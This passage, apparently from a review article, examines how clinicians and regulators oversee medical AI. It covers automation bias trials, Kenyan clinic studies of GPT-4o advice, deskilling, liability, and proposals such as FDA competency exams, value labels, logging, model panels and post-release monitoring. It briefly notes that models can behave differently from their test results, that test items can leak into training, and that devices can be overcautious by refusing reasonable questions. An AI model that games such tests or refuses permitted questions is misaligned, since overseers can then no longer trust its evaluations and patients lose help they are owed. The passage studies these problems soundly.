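A reviewer can check advice more easily with evidence that the software didn't supply. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, used a similar design with ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests. Each piece of advice they saw came with a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial can't separate the effect of the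 traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. A wrong answer could also get a green light if the rating models all make the same mistake.

Sources that the software chooses are less independent than they look. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians, nearly all dermatologists, questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answers with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

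Physicians were much less likely to keep a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the software's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the software was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support the software's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a radiologist who compares the nodule with an old scan has a better check than one who reads the guideline the software picked out.

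### Time and authority in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined clinicians' review of AI advice under ordinary working conditions. At 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, staff could press a button for advice from GPT-4o. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor, and they kept full authority over their decisions. A panel of physicians checked 1,469 visits and found harmful recommendations in 115. The clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42. Follow-up found that no patient had been harmed as a result.

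In 118 visits, the tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes, so its benefits and dangers affected similar numbers of patients. The researchers couldn't tell from these records whether patients were better off overall.

They then ran a randomised trial in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without a version that gave advice automatically. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the AI, but the difference could have been due to chance.

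Clinicians in this trial often didn't follow good advice. The software issued a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4%. Most of the unjustified responses must therefore have been failures to follow sound advice, which suggests that clinicians' authority to refuse advice doesn't help much if they can't tell which advice to refuse.

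Lack of time was probably part of the problem. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians with the software had no extra time to check it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites evidence that clinicians become less likely to accept an alert as the same kind keeps appearing. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because working conditions keep clinicians from seriously questioning the software. The Kenyan results support a milder conclusion, since clinicians ignored 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations.

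### Losing practice

A reviewer's skill may also fade. In a 2025 study that Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They counted only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

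The doctors may have come to depend on the prompts, which is the most obvious explanation, but the study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so the patients may also have differed. For example, if doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Sánchez also points to possible seasonal changes and the short follow-up, and regards the result as an early warning that doesn't show whether a loss of skill would last.

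Even if the loss is real, patients could still gain overall while the software is running. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss would matter when the software fails or misses something, because that is when the hospital is counting on the doctor. A hospital could monitor the loss by having doctors do some cases without the software.

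### Are doctor and AI better than AI alone?

A doctor working with AI doesn't always do better than either alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on six difficult written cases. The physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little.

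*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results for the physicians. In 2025, physicians who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those without it, though they took longer. In 2026, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Chanda and colleagues' study supports a similar conclusion. Its figures imply that the software alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than physicians who had seen its answer. The physicians would have been right in 94% if they had always recognised the right answer when either they or the software had it. They had useful knowledge that the software lacked, but couldn't reliably tell when to use it.

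Across a wider range of tasks, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that 76 of 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI reported benefits from using it. But improving on a clinician alone is easier than improving on the AI alone. The researchers also cite an analysis of 52 studies in which human-AI teams rarely outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. Exceptions include software for detecting bleeding in the brain, which worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

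The strongest evidence for combining AI with clinician review comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, which suggests that the lighter workload didn't lead radiologists to miss more cancers. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

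Sánchez suggests that the results differ because the tasks differ. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked, but checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify, which fits this explanation. For the 74-year-old, the radiologist can easily confirm that there is a nodule where the software marked one, but it is much harder to confirm that the chance of cancer is 25% and not 10%.

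These results don't yet justify removing the doctor, because most of the language-model trials used written cases, and a doctor with a real patient also has to gather the facts and learn what the patient wants.

### Ways to arrange the review

Hospitals can give clinicians different roles, each with its own weakness:

| Arrangement | When a person looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff compare stored outputs with what happened, but nobody uses them in care | It doesn't show how clinicians would react |
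| Sign-off before action | Before anything happens to the patient | Approval can become a habit |
| Software as a safety net | The clinician decides first, then the software checks | The clinician may ignore the alerts |
| Delayed review | Later, possibly for several patients together | The reviewer may never meet the patient |
| Review of flagged cases | Only when the software is uncertain or finds something | Nobody sees its confident mistakes |
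| Autonomous action within limits | Afterwards, often for a sample | A mistake may already have caused harm |

In 2025, Google tested delayed review with a version of AMIE that questions patients but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. AMIE drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, which a primary care physician later edits and approves. This lets one physician supervise many conversations without being present. But the physician depends largely on AMIE's account of what the patient said, so the check is less independent than a second consultation.

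Reviewing only some cases saves more time. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes accepting outputs that are predicted to be right, rejecting those predicted to be wrong, and sending only borderline ones to a person. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a partly similar system for prostate scans, which rules out cancer in clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. Users can also send a case themselves, for instance if the image is poor. Both plans depend on the software correctly identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong.

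Some systems act before any clinician reviews their output. One checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye, without a specialist reading the images. In its main trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those with retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Skipping review is easier to defend here because the system answers one narrow question and a positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist rather than straight to treatment.

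In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic would renew some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would first review 250 renewals in each class of drug, which should reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be about a 78% chance that the 250 contained none.

Agents such as MIRA, which order tests and prescribe, will probably need closer oversight for some actions than for others. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) proposes letting agents gather information and prepare work, but requiring a clinician's approval for actions with serious consequences. An agent could then look up a guideline by itself but would need approval to book a biopsy.

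A clinician who checks patients one at a time can still miss a fault that shows up only across thousands of cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor would have noticed some false alarms but could hardly have worked out these rates. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians.

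### Can a reviewer catch a mismatch of values?

In the experiments with planted errors, a careful physician could in principle have found the mistake by checking the facts of the case. If software recommends a biopsy to the patient who is tired of hospitals, there may be no such mistake to find. A radiologist could check everything on the screen, correctly find nothing wrong, and approve a recommendation that doesn't suit this patient.

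Flagging uncertain cases wouldn't help, because software can rate its advice as medically certain without any information about the patient's wishes. For example, renewing a prescription can be medically correct for a patient who would prefer to stop taking the drug. Delayed review could make things worse if the software never collected the patient's wishes, since the reviewer would have no record of them to compare with the advice.

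Reviewers also have their own priorities. In Chandak and colleagues' study, physicians differed widely in how much weight they gave to a patient's wishes, so a reviewer could approve the software's priorities because they match the reviewer's. The patient is a better judge of whether those priorities fit the patient's own, but can't object to a cut-off that nobody has mentioned. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* also treats it as an open question whether patients can still say no once machines act without oversight.

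A clinician could catch many of these mismatches by asking what the patient wants, writing it down before opening the recommendation, and then comparing the two. Researchers could test this as they test for automation bias, by giving clinicians recommendations that are medically sound but conflict with what the patient has said, and counting how many the clinicians approve.

### Who is blamed?

The reviewer usually remains responsible for the decision, even when they lack the means to check it properly. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes this imbalance in the discharge of newborns from hospital. Staff who recognised or reported a concern didn't necessarily control the final decision, and clinicians stayed responsible for documents after software took over drafting them.

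Malpractice law generally asks whether a doctor departed from customary care. Sánchez points out that using AI isn't yet customary and that failing to use it isn't yet negligent. A doctor may therefore be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for overriding the software. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a serious condition. They were more likely to side with the patient if AI had detected the condition than if AI had missed it too. Mock jurors don't hear a full trial, but a radiologist who knows of this result has a reason to agree with the software. With the lung nodule, the legally safest choice for the radiologist might be a biopsy that the patient doesn't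 want. Sánchez notes that nobody has tested whether AI leads to more defensive testing.

Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Some provider groups want developers to be held accountable as well.

The same article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than "the software recommended it." For the 74-year-old, the note might read, "Patient understands that the chance of cancer is about one in four and prefers another scan in three months." This note would help defend the radiologist if the nodule turned out to be cancer, and the radiologist could write it only after asking the patient.

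## What other forms of oversight have been proposed?

A radiologist who asks a patient about a biopsy and writes down the answer protects one patient. Other proposals would check the software itself, before or while hospitals use it. A few of these checks already exist in some places, but most are still ideas. They are generally better at finding wrong answers than at finding advice that doesn't suit the patient.

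### Testing whether patients do better

The most direct check is a trial that compares patients whose clinicians use the software with patients whose clinicians don't, and counts deaths, complications or hospital readmissions. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for such trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small and fairly uniform groups of patients.

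The search may have missed trials that didn't name the device or that appeared only in another country's registry. Some devices don't need an outcome trial, such as software that measures something a radiologist can easily measure by hand. But even if the true number were ten times as high, nearly all the devices would still lack this evidence.

Lunde blames the shortage partly on money and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. American rules also let many developers get clearance by showing that a device is similar to one already on sale, so they have little reason to pay for a trial. Other countries often rely on the FDA's decision, including poorer countries where nobody has tested the device on local patients.

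Trials also have to be large when bad outcomes are rare. In the Kenyan trial of AI advice, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. That is more than twice as many patients in total as the Kenyan trial had. The developer may have replaced the model by the time such a trial ends.

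Researchers also have to choose which outcomes a trial measures. If a trial of nodule software measured only survival, the program that sends the most people for biopsy might rank highest, even if some of those patients were tired of hospitals. Researchers could avoid this by also recording whether patients got the care they wanted, as Debrabander and Mertes suggested for cancer software.

### Examining software like a doctor

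In August 2026, the FDA asked whether it should assess generative AI devices the way medical schools assess students, by testing a sample of their knowledge and skills and then supervising their practice. Schools can't test a student on every patient the student will meet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not a draft rule, and the agency leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

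*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's reasoning that ordinary software can be tested by running a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. A chatbot accepts any question and can answer the same one differently each time, so there may be too many possibilities to sample.

The amount of testing would depend on how independently the software acts and how serious a mistake would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk rating. By the same logic, showing the 74-year-old's doctor a 25% estimate would count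 as less directive than recommending a biopsy.

Under one proposal, developers would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, lists ten areas to test. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question, and working for different groups of patients. Agents would also need to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. A device could fail the tests by being too cautious, for example by refusing to answer reasonable questions or sending everyone to the emergency department.

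The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. This could mean running the device on old records, using actors as patients, or carrying out a full prospective study, which the FDA wouldn't require for every device.

None of the ten areas covers whether the software's explanations reflect how it produced its advice, or whether that advice changes when the patient's priorities do. The closest area is communication, which includes a check for coercive language.

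Setting the pass mark is also difficult. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible benchmarks, a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". Either could work for a diagnosis, though the FDA would have to decide whether to use generalists or specialists, but they don't work well when the right choice depends on the patient. Chandak and colleagues found that physicians often disagree about such cases, so an examiner might have no consensus to mark against.

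Exam results have also been an unreliable guide to how models behave, as the tests with planted hints showed. The FDA acknowledges that public test questions can leak into training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients.

### How people responded to the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate what they make. This argument is strong when it concerns the model's accuracy, but weaker when a hospital has chosen the alert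 level or given its clinicians no time to check the advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for general "competency", which could suggest that software has human-like ability. The Chamber would instead test how well a device performs its intended tasks. That seems sensible, since models that do well at final diagnosis can be much weaker at listing possible diagnoses. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in a device's position on the risk grid could greatly change what its developer has to do.

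Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the exam and the later confirmation are mostly existing kinds of device testing under new names. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide what counts as good enough, which she thinks should come before any discussion of test methods. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

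The disagreement over new rules dates back to at least January 2025, when *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device makers' lobby group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on other AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came years later.

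### Labels that disclose values

The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a 2026 proposal in *NEJM AI* by Isaac Kohane and colleagues to label medical AI with the priorities built into it. In their example, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A system set up by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one set up by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, and the patient wouldn't know that money had influenced it.

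Kohane and colleagues also describe a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements and has not eaten more in the past day, but her weight is stable. When asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Of fourteen language models, some recommended intervening by force, and others recommended respecting her refusal or watching and waiting. A hospital could therefore buy a model without knowing whether it would recommend force-feeding her.

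A "Values In the Model" label would have two parts. In the first, the developer would state any viewpoint the system was built to take, such as that of a hospital paid for each service, and whether training had pushed it towards more treatment. The second would report the system's answers to many test cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would answer the same cases, so the label might show that the system's answers usually matched those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

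Only the developer knows some of this information, but it also has a reason to leave out anything unflattering. Independent testers could check the second part. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a suitable rule for device exams, that the graders should be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. Independence matters here because the project behind the labels has industry support. The HMS Center for Bioethics lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Palantir among the supporters of its 2025 conference, which worked on ways to test the values of medical AI. That doesn't show that the companies influenced the proposal, but it is a good reason for somebody else to run the tests.

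The testers would have to use the same version of the model and the same instructions as the hospital, because telling a model to act on behalf of an insurer can reverse its advice. They would also have to replace the test cases regularly, since developers may train later models on them.

A label with a heading like "puts autonomy first" could overstate the evidence. The models' top priorities in Chandak and colleagues' study depended heavily on disputed tags. For two of the 12 models and 14 of the 25 physicians, 50 cases weren't enough to show that they weighted the four principles unequally. A safer label would report actual choices, such as how often the model recommended treatment that the patient had refused.

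Nobody has yet shown that such labels improve decisions. Even an accurate label describes only what a system tends to do, so the doctor still has to ask the 74-year-old about the biopsy. The most useful line on the nodule software's label might be "recommends a biopsy above 20%".

### Keeping a log

Labels are based on test cases, and a model may behave differently with real patients. Kohane and colleagues therefore also support MEDLOG, a proposed system that would record what medical AI does along with the full clinical context. For the nodule, a useful entry might include the model version, the scan, the 25% estimate, the recommendation, the radiologist's decision and what the nodule turned out to be.

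A single log entry would help somebody investigate an injury, and thousands of them together could reveal faults that no single doctor would notice, such as the ones researchers found in the Epic Sepsis Model. Investigators could also rerun logged cases with one fact changed to see what had influenced the advice.

A log doesn't prevent anything unless somebody reads it and can act on it. It would also hold a lot of private information. And if nobody asked the patients what they wanted, even a complete log couldn't show whether the advice suited them.

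### Asking several models

A hospital could also put each case to several models, so that one model's mistakes or priorities don't reach every patient. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 of cases, or about 90%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Real models probably share some mistakes, which would put the majority's accuracy between these two figures, because their developers use much of the same text and similar training methods.

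The closest real test is the traffic-light trial, in which three language models rated ChatGPT's advice. The trial couldn't isolate the effect of those ratings.

When the disagreement is about values, a majority vote would hide what the patient needs to know. Showing the patient each reasonable option and the case for it would be better. Chandak and colleagues describe this as one form of pluralism in AI. But all 12 of their models gave the patient's wishes less weight than the physicians did, so a panel of these models could look balanced and still be biased against those wishes.

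### Forbidding the worst advice

Cohen, Nissanholtz-Gannot and Adler (2026), in *The AI inversion model*, suggest that it may be easier to block clearly bad advice than to define good advice. Their filter turns a recommendation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares this with two reference points. One, which they call "Absolute Evil", represents complete indifference to suffering and draws on psychiatric descriptions of psychopathy. The other represents justified medical care. The software would update both every day from court rulings, laws and writing on medical ethics. The score is:

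$$P=\frac{S_{bad}}{S_{good}+S_{bad}}$$

*S*_bad and *S*_good measure how similar the recommendation is to each reference point, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. The filter approves a recommendation if *P* is below 0.45, and blocks it and calls for a person if *P* is above 0.55. Cohen and colleagues don't say what the filter does with scores in between, and they describe both cut-offs as placeholders.

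In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, software suggests starting an operation without checking that someone has signed the consent form. The suggestion's similarity is 0.85 to the bad reference point and 0.15 to the good one, so *P* is 0.85 and the filter stops the operation. But they invented the examples and collected no data, so nobody knows whether real recommendations would get such clear scores.

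The formula can block a recommendation that resembles neither reference point, yet allow one that strongly resembles the bad reference point. The filter blocks a recommendation with similarities of 0.03 and 0.02 because *P* is 0.60, but allows one with similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 because *P* is only 0.53. Because the filter compares meanings in text, harmful advice in compassionate language might also pass.

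Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that blocking bad advice doesn't settle conflicts between good aims, such as respecting a patient's wishes and protecting their health. Biopsy and waiting are both acceptable for the 74-year-old, so a perfect filter would allow either.

Fixed limits are easier to check when they apply to a specific action. For example, a hospital system can block surgery from being scheduled unless the record contains a signed consent form. Innolitics describes a similar design in UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc talks with patients in ordinary language, but a fixed protocol limits what its language model can decide.

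### Hospital committees

A hospital committee can examine things that a national regulator can't, such as how well a model works on local patients. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises organisations that use these tools to plan how they will choose suppliers, test products locally, train staff and report incidents. Doctors may also want a formal role. Gold (2026) submitted a resolution on the subject, *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, to a section of the AMA.

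A committee could run the nodule software on the hospital's own scans without showing clinicians the results, choose the alert level and decide when clinicians should depart from it. It could also require staff to record the patient's preference before opening the software's recommendation. Hospitals have influenced similar choices before, such as the race adjustment in the kidney-function equation.

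However, the hospital in Kohane and colleagues' back-pain example would profit from the MRI, so its committee might not object to the software's advice. Including patients on the committee and publishing the alert level would help. Small, rural and safety-net hospitals may also lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI, according to an American Hospital Association warning reported by 24x7. If oversight depended on committees, patients at those hospitals would get less protection.

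### Watching the software after release

In a discussion paper, the FDA suggests three ways to monitor a device in use: repeating its original exam, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and looking for a gradual decline in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though somebody would have to test those systems too. Repeating the exam would be particularly useful when a supplier updates the language model inside a device, because the device's developer may not have chosen the change.

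A hospital could also check the nodule model's estimates against patients' outcomes. If the estimates are accurate, about 25 of every 100 patients with an estimate near 25% will turn out to have cancer, though the number will usually vary by chance between 16 and 34. A count of 10 would be a clear warning that the estimates are too high. But an early count could mislead, because the hospital gets results sooner for nodules it biopsies than for those it only watches.

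The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says that studies before release can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics' clients would benefit from the change. The point about testing only one version is convincing, because products are updated, but the first patients would bear more of the risk and might not know it. Lenz says the FDA has offered similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

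There is also no agreement about who should do the monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that, in response to a separate FDA request, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements.

Monitoring is normally used to detect errors, but it could also detect advice that doesn't suit patients. If many people refuse a recommended biopsy after a doctor has explained the choice, the risk threshold for recommending one may be too low for them. A low refusal rate would be less informative, since patients may agree only because nobody told them that waiting was reasonable.

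### Comparing the proposals

None of these proposals would explain to the doctor why the model estimated a 25% chance of cancer. Logging comes closest, because it keeps the inputs needed to investigate the estimate later.

| Proposal | Main failure it addresses | Evidence so far | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome trials | Wrong answers, and wrong values if the trial measures what patients wanted | Strong where trials exist, but few do | Slow and expensive, and the model may change |
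| Competence exams | Wrong answers | Models' exam scores are an unreliable guide to their behaviour | No clear pass mark, especially for value judgements |
| Value labels | Wrong or hidden values | Models do differ in their choices, but nobody has shown that labels help | Developers may leave things out, and a label can't describe the patient |
| Logging | Wrong or unexplained answers | Large reviews of records have exposed faults | Somebody has to read the log and protect patients' privacy |
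| Panels of models | Wrong answers, and one model's values reaching everyone | One trial of a related idea, with unclear results | Models can share mistakes and priorities |
| Fixed prohibitions | Clearly unacceptable advice | None for the inversion model, though narrow limits are already in use | They can't choose between two acceptable options |
| Hospital committees | Wrong answers and badly chosen alert levels | A few examples of hospitals challenging a model | Uneven resources and conflicts of interest |
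| Monitoring after release | Wrong answers that appear or increase over time | Independent checks have found serious faults in software already in use | Patients may come to harm before anyone notices |
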